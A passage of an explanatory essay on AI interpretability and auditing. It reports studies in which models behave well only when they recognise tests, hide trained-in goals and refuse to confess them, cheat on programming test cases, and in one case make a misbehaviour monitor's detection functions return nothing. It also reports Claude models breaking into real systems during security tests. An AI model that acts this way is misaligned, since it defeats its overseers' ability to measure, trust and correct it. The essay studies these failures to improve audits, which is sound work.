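The percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 explanations is positive, so a low rate per explanation can become a high rate per transcript. If each explanation had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 39 percent of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Given the results for ordinary conversations, the real false-alarm rate must be much lower. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected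 awareness less often than the model openly stated its suspicion, and even tokens next to such statements had explanations that showed no sign of awareness.

### How often the explanations are wrong

Verbalisers often confabulate, describing things the model never saw. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split explanations into separate claims and check each against the original text. The text supported about 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

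Lek and colleagues tested the four versions that Anthropic released for open models and found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the explanations. One passage gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three different names for him, all wrong.

The same explanations were still very informative. A judge given only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the passage from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three models, the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, but they also contained more unsupported claims and writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on Claude models.

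These figures come from checking claims against the text, so they are not error rates for claims about the model's reasoning. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of its poem, the explanations mentioned a rabbit, which had not appeared in the text. The check would count this as unsupported, but the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". A claim about the text can also be true without describing anything that affected the model's output. Still, claims about the text are easy to check, and frequent errors in them are a reason to distrust claims that nobody can check.

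### Starting from false descriptions

Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the truth of the explanations depends on the warm start. They trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses, and the other from descriptions they had told Claude to make false. A model then judged how many of the resulting claims were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

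| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning (%) | Plausible claims after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The two versions reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one made about a tenth as many plausible claims as the other, possibly because reconstruction depended mostly on a few true details. Even when Claude was supposed to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Another autoencoder, which started from only the final paragraph of each description, about the last token, reached 0.67.

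The false claims may also have carried information. If passages about exercise consistently produce false claims about exercise books, the reconstructor can learn to associate those claims with exercise. Training wouldn't select against such claims, because they can help tell activations apart. In a related test, the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description. Reinforcement learning soon removed it, since it didn't vary with the passage and so couldn't help.

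Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the experiment used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own version for that model. Even the normal version made far fewer true claims than the Opus 4.6 one, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. The Opus version explained less of the variance (0.61) despite making more true claims, which is further evidence that the reconstruction score is a poor measure of whether the claims are true.

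### Useful leads that need other evidence

Denamganaï tested directly whether these explanations help a reader to reject a false account. For each of roughly 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several rivals with one or two false claims. A judge then tried to pick out the true one using the explanation. The score was the share of the possible improvement over a judge with a mismatched explanation:

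> gain = (score − mismatched score) / (perfect score − mismatched score)

The gain was 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for the larger Gemma-3-12B. A judge that could read the conversation gained at least 92 percent. The explanations were much more useful for identifying the conversation an activation came from, as expected, since the training rewards identification.

Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations reveal a cause that the conversation doesn't show. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a hint, and rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could recover this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. If an explanation omits an influence, that is therefore weak evidence that the influence played no part.

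A person can use an explanation to decide what to investigate, but needs other evidence before accepting it. If a verbaliser applied to a lender's language model kept producing phrases about poor neighbourhoods, an auditor would have a reason to change the postcode and rerun the application. If the decision changed, that would be evidence of discrimination even if every other detail in the explanation were wrong. Without that test, the auditor couldn't rule out that the phrases came from the verbaliser's own associations, because it is also a language model and could infer more than the activation contains.

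Anthropic's researchers say they read the explanations for themes and try to corroborate what they find by other methods. They still find the explanations valuable because an investigator often doesn't know what to ask. It is hard to think of a question that would have revealed the early references to Russian, and asking an oracle whether the user was Russian might have prompted it to answer yes. Because the explanations are plain text, auditing agents can also search large numbers of them.

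The method needs about 500 tokens to explain each activation, which limits how widely it can be used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even so, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it out.

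## Whether an explanation gives control

An auditor who finds that a lender's model relies on postcodes will usually want someone to act on the finding. People expect a good explanation to help with this, and they often say that it gives them control. Control here can mean prediction, modification or oversight. Prediction is knowing what the model will do in untried cases. Modification is changing the model's behaviour as intended, without side effects. Oversight is a person's ability to catch and correct the model's errors, as a loan officer does by overruling a bad refusal. An explanation can help with one of these without helping with the others.

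### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Someone who knows the lender's two-line rule can predict every decision the lender will make. Nobody understands a large model that completely, but researchers hoped that even a partial understanding would make their predictions more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this hope by building detectors for harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot and trying them on requests disguised by new jailbreaks.

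The researchers compared ordinary linear probes, which read the whole activation, with sparse probes, which read only a few features of a sparse autoencoder. People can inspect those features one by one. The researchers expected the ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and the sparse probe to rely on relevant concepts such as danger or violence.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes that used a single feature could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed important concepts or whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few concepts.

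The legible features did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such patterns about as well.

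### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that the way to change a fact in a model is to find where the model stores it and make the edit there. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open language model, could complete correctly.

They located the facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the part of the prompt that names the subject, which usually makes the correct answer much less probable, and then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence saying which city the Space Needle is in, and the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to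 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, which rewrites weights in a single layer, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. Edits at layer 6 scored 99 percent on average, and those at every other layer tested except the last scored above 96 percent.

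Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. Edits worked almost everywhere, so there was little variation left to explain, but the result also held for other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. For other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation.

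Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." GPT-J is small and dated, and facts in short sentences are a simple kind of knowledge, so larger models might behave differently.

The experiment also shows that a successful edit doesn't confirm that the model normally uses the edited part to produce the behaviour that changed. ROME worked even at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Researchers had often relied on such edits to check claims about what a component does. Similarly, a lender could cancel the influence of postcodes by adding a correction to the final score, even though the final step had nothing to do with how the model came to use postcodes.

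### Steering compared with asking

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. In the simplest version, the researcher adds a direction that is supposed to represent a concept, as in the edits to Othello-GPT's board.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing the direction with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples), two ordinary ways of changing a model's behaviour. The task was to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts for each layer they tested in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

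A second language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so side effects lower it sharply. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

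| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature labelled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
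| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model worked best, and autoencoder features did far worse than either prompting or fine-tuning. The linear probe in the table was among the best detectors but among the worst at steering, so a direction that is excellent for detecting a concept can be nearly useless for producing it. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one with the matching label, greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

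Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically generated feature labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by instead matching features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's score but still fell short of prompting. They consider prompting hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

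Better labels therefore help, but a feature that is easy to label isn't necessarily good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by AxBench's steering score. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could describe a feature and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

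Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This improved steering by 52.5 percent over an earlier selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero among the selected features.

Some knowledge of a mechanism seems to help with steering. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. This fits the other results, because steering depends on what a feature affects, and descriptions of features usually concern what activates them.

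### A suspicious score of zero

Steering has been more useful for testing models than for running them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes what happened when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which might be the only reason it behaved well.

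Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to evaluation awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases, up from zero. The original score was therefore not evidence of how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

The 8 percent figure isn't the rate of misbehaviour in real use either. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, and the tests were still artificial situations that Anthropic designed. The direction might also represent something besides evaluation awareness, such as general caution, and removing that could itself increase misbehaviour. Ruling this out requires other evidence, such as a test of whether equally large changes along unrelated directions have the same effect.

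Still, the experiment gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a reassuring result, even without an explanation of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. Prompting would have been a poor substitute because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Oversight depends on people as well as on the model. In 2023, Jabbour and other researchers published a randomised study in *JAMA* of 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw predictions from a standard AI model for some patients and deliberately biased predictions for others. One bias was to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

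The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions either alone or with heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced each one. For biased predictions, the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, so a careful clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
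| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

These changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 percent without AI. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from biased advice, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be systematically biased in this way, so training might have improved the results.

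The evidence on explanations in general is also discouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Giving people explanations made no significant difference to this result.

An explanation can make errors harder to catch. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and other researchers had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made participants more likely to rely on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. In the same year, Steyvers and other researchers found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers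 were no more accurate.

Sources and inconsistencies both give people something to check. In 2023, Vasconcelos and other researchers studied the effort of checking in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from an AI. The explanation showed the AI's route, so people could check whether it ran through a wall. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers on hard mazes, where checking a route took much less effort than finding one, but didn't help on easy mazes, which people could easily solve themselves.

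This suggests that an explanation would help a loan officer if it cites something the officer can check. "The model refused because the file lists debts of 12 thousand" gives a figure that the officer can compare with a bank statement in a minute. "Debts contributed −0.1 to the score" may be just as faithful, but the officer can't tell from it whether the refusal was a mistake.

### Practical tests and the case for full understanding

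Results like these have changed how leading laboratories judge interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the Google DeepMind team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. It could improve that score but couldn't say what the improvement would let anyone do. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as the test of probes for harmful intent.

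The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal. It advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting and probing, and to develop complicated ones only when these fail. The team still sees some use in reverse engineering, but thinks near-complete understanding is far out of reach. Nanda, who leads the team, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there was no clear path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

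Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey adds the practical reason that when a model misbehaves, investigators need to find out why and can't wait for a complete theory of neural networks. The team is still doing basic research, including on how models generalise from their training.

Defenders of the older goal object that nobody can plan scientific breakthroughs this way. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and a field that funds only work with a foreseeable use may never make such discoveries. Supporters of the practical approach reply that most progress comes from smaller steps and AI is advancing too quickly for safety research to wait for a breakthrough.

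*the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that practical benchmarks compare work on a model's internals, which is resource-intensive, with less demanding methods that don't try to explain anything. Research then survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay recommends committing either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, because in practice work on the metric displaces work on understanding.

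Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores barely predict usefulness for steering partly supports the practical approach, because it means a tool's usefulness has to be tested directly. But the edits to GPT-J support the critics, because they show that an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. A lender that only wants its model to stop using postcodes can judge a method by whether the decisions change and the rest of the model still works. An applicant who wants to know whether the model used their postcode last month needs a true account of that decision, which a high steering score wouldn't provide.

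Proxy tasks can also stop measuring what researchers care about. The DeepMind team acknowledges this risk and advises researchers to look for flaws in their own tasks. Anthropic's alignment tests had this problem with Sonnet 4.5, whose perfect score partly reflected its ability to recognise when it was being tested.

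## What an audit can certify

An audit tests a stated claim about a model. Either someone other than the builder runs the test, or the builder runs it under rules fixed in advance. The claim determines what evidence the auditor needs. An auditor could check decisions to test a claim about behaviour such as "The model wrongly refuses fewer than one applicant in 1,000". The claim "Postcodes play no part in refusals" is about explanatory reasons and is much harder to test.

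Developers of large models make broader claims. In a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic claimed that any model trained under its current practices is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". METR (2026), an outside organization, reviewed this claim and the evidence for it.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the black-box and white-box kinds. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. An auditor may also receive explanations from the developer or the model itself.

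| The auditor has | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | That the model fails on certain inputs, and roughly how often it fails on inputs like those tested | Why it fails, and how it behaves on other inputs |
| Explanations from the provider | Whether the stated reasons fit the decisions the auditor can see | Whether they are the real reasons |
| Parameters and activations | Which internal changes alter the output | Whether another account of the mechanism fits equally well |
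| Training data and records | Where a fault may have come from | How the finished model behaves |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but think it is not enough. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether harmful abilities resurface.

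Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against such tailoring than any number of sample conversations. This is true in principle, but an auditor can try only some classifiers, and the model may use information that those classifiers cannot detect.

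Internal evidence can also support two interpretations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes "doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. An auditor would need sentences from outside the training data to tell which it detects. Lee and colleagues would accept a finding about a model's internals as an evaluation only if tests could prove it wrong, other researchers could reproduce it, and it predicted new behaviour.

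### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose that an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random from the same population as real use, runs the model on each independently, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

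The auditor can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails at most about 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, it would still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show this. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials.

Whether a 0.1 percent failure rate is good enough depends on the failure. A lender might correct 1,000 wrongful refusals on appeal, but it would be a disaster if a software agent deleted a company's records 1,000 times. The trials must also be independent. If an auditor writes ten prompts and paraphrases each 300 times, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials would.

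### When use differs from the test

The bound applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses everyone whose file lists two addresses, and one in 10,000 of the files available for testing is like this. The chance that 3,000 random files include none of them is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent, so the model will probably pass. If the lender then starts advertising to students, and 2 percent of its new applicants list two addresses, the model will wrongly refuse 20,000 of every million new applicants.

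A model that recognises tests creates a similar gap, and random sampling does not close it. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the trials measure only its failure rate under suspicion, and running more of them does not show how often it fails in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some of Anthropic's tests when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. For a model like this, black-box results are not guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says they are.

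One remedy is to make tests more realistic. For the UK's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI laboratory, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The institute reports no sabotage by the three Anthropic models among them. When it ran real tasks through its simulation software, the models could not reliably tell them from the original records of use. But the scenarios designed to test safety, which matter most here, remained somewhat recognisable. The institute adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

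In a separate review of Anthropic's report, METR (2026) raised a similar concern about Opus 4.6, saying that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

Auditors can use tools such as natural language autoencoders to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, or they can avoid invented scenarios. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* describes research in which replaying real conversations measured misbehaviour more accurately. It also describes models that later scored as safer on benchmarks because their training data discussed the design of evaluations, so the problem could get worse.

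### Explanations from the audited party

So far we have assumed that the builder is honest, but a company that wants to hide discrimination can interfere with the evidence. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, US communities and German borrowers to build classifiers that decided only by race or gender. LIME and SHAP nevertheless produced innocuous explanations for them. The deception works because both methods run the model on artificial inputs, and a model can be built to treat these differently from real ones.

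A program could discriminate against real applicants but treat an auditor's artificial inputs fairly. An auditor can uncover the discrimination by comparing the program's decisions about real applicants across groups. White-box access would also help, because the auditor could look for the part of the program that separates artificial inputs from real ones.

The company might instead supply a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and serves as an explanation of it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji et al., 2019) showed that a search through possible surrogates can find one that closely matches an unfair model but looks fair. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. A surrogate that rejects ten of those 60 white applicants and approves ten more Black applicants agrees with the model on 90 percent of decisions, but it shrinks the gap in approval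 rates from 30 percentage points to 10.

Checking the surrogate on new cases may not expose the problem. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such surrogates can also match the original model's decisions about people they were not built to explain. They suggest calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate could look while still matching the model closely. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence of a fair model. An auditor who has the original model's decisions can avoid the problem by measuring the fairness of those decisions directly.

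A company may be able to mislead people without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they had belonged to that group, but it tells them instead that they would have got it with twice the income. Both statements may be true, and the applicant has no way to know that the bank chose between them.

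In 2020, Le Merrer and Trédan compared a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away and lies about why. They proved that a user who receives a single explanation cannot rule out such a lie, because the provider can always construct a false reason that fits the decision. Users who pool their explanations might find contradictions, but Le Merrer and Trédan calculated that this is unlikely in practice.

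To establish which model made a decision, an auditor needs a record that the provider cannot change afterwards. A lender could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its model with a regulator, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single parameter. It could also log every application and decision. An auditor could then rerun a random sample of the logged applications on the model that matches the fingerprint and check that the decisions are the same. This would establish which model made the decisions, and the auditor could then test its reasons.

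Companies object that such access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues point to precedents in other industries, such as nuclear inspectors who work on site and financial auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. A company could also let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without copying the parameters.

### What a true or false explanation is worth

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations help an auditor. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to use ten details to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the details. Some copies learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false one, and some weren't trained to explain their decisions. The auditor, an AI agent, saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict others.

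| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy with true explanations (%) | Accuracy with no explanation training (%) | Accuracy with false explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| The best gradient-based attribution | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

The model's own explanation improved accuracy more than any other information when it was true, but slightly reduced accuracy when it was false. Attribution improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points in all three conditions. A real auditor doesn't know which condition applies, so attribution may be the better choice even though it is not always the most accurate. Most of the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. When the rule used four details and the model had not been trained to give explanations,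 every method was right only about 57 to 61 percent of the time.

### Hunting for planted faults

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model, such as the hidden rules in *Pando*, and asking people or agents who don't know what the fault is to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and other researchers, three of the four teams investigating a model found its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it.

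Later that year, Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones help in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

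| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| A helper model that wrote many passages for the target to continue | 58.0 |
| A helper model that set up many conversations for the target to continue as the user | 53.2 |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. The effect of white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

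Some tools found relevant evidence that the agents failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the known test cases. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering did worse because it made models report faults they didn't have, which led the agents to investigate the wrong things.

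*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results with an adapter, a set of added parameters that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. Agents using it on the AuditBench models succeeded 59 percent of the time, versus 44 percent for the best white-box method in the same comparison. An auditor has to attach the adapter to the model, so someone with only black-box access couldn't use it.

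### Three saboteurs among five models

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

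The auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97 percent of being a saboteur and each benign model a probability below 50 percent. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for misbehaviour. The saboteur stopped the crashes by making the program's detection functions return nothing.

The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them, partly because even the benign versions behaved erratically. The human found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

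Another transcript shows how an audit's conclusion can depend on access to a model's reasoning. An employee demanded that a saboteur release a model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur referred to its hidden goal, wondered whether the request was a test, and noted that following security policy might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

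Treutlein and colleagues did not train these models to hide their sabotage, and they name concealment, subtler sabotage and evaluation awareness as the next things to test. Their result is evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but it is much weaker evidence that a model that passes has no hidden goals.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

How often an audit finds planted faults predicts how often it will find natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

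An investigator using an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, identified the planted quirk in 41.1 percent of cases on average. The rate was only 10.8 percent when the researchers instead built the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. It was 16.3 percent for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The tools also worked best when they could compare the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted, and there may be no such copy for a natural fault.

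Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that affect the audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the original training had made them worse at conversation and made their written reasoning less natural. Retraining them by another method largely fixed both problems.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Race bias was the easiest for an auditing agent to find and age bias the hardest. Agents with only black-box access usually did better when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias. The tools revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. More realistic models are therefore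 not always harder to audit, and lowering all the benchmark scores would not correct them. The scores are more useful for comparing tools, provided the comparison covers several ways of planting the fault.

### What audit laws ask for

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before they use such a tool, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's. If a tool selects 40 percent of white candidates and 30 percent of Black candidates, the ratio for Black candidates is 0.75. The law does not set a ratio that a tool must reach.

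The same calculation would show part of the effect of the lender's two-line rule. If 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants with high enough incomes live in listed postcodes, the ratio is 0.5. But the audit would not identify the postcode list as the cause. The New York law comes closest to requiring reasons where it makes employers tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, but this doesn't explain why the tool rejected a particular candidate.

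In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law that covers the developers of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers of these models to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The audits concern how a company manages serious risks, and an auditor could complete one without establishing why a model took any particular action. Some laws give individuals a right to an explanation, but they are separate from these audit requirements.

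## One investigation: why Claude models attacked real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. It first said the models had mistaken the systems for part of a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that this explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. By then, its researchers had also questioned the models, rerun them on edited transcripts and examined their internal states. Few developers have publicly investigated a model's reasons as thoroughly.

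### Two explanations

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

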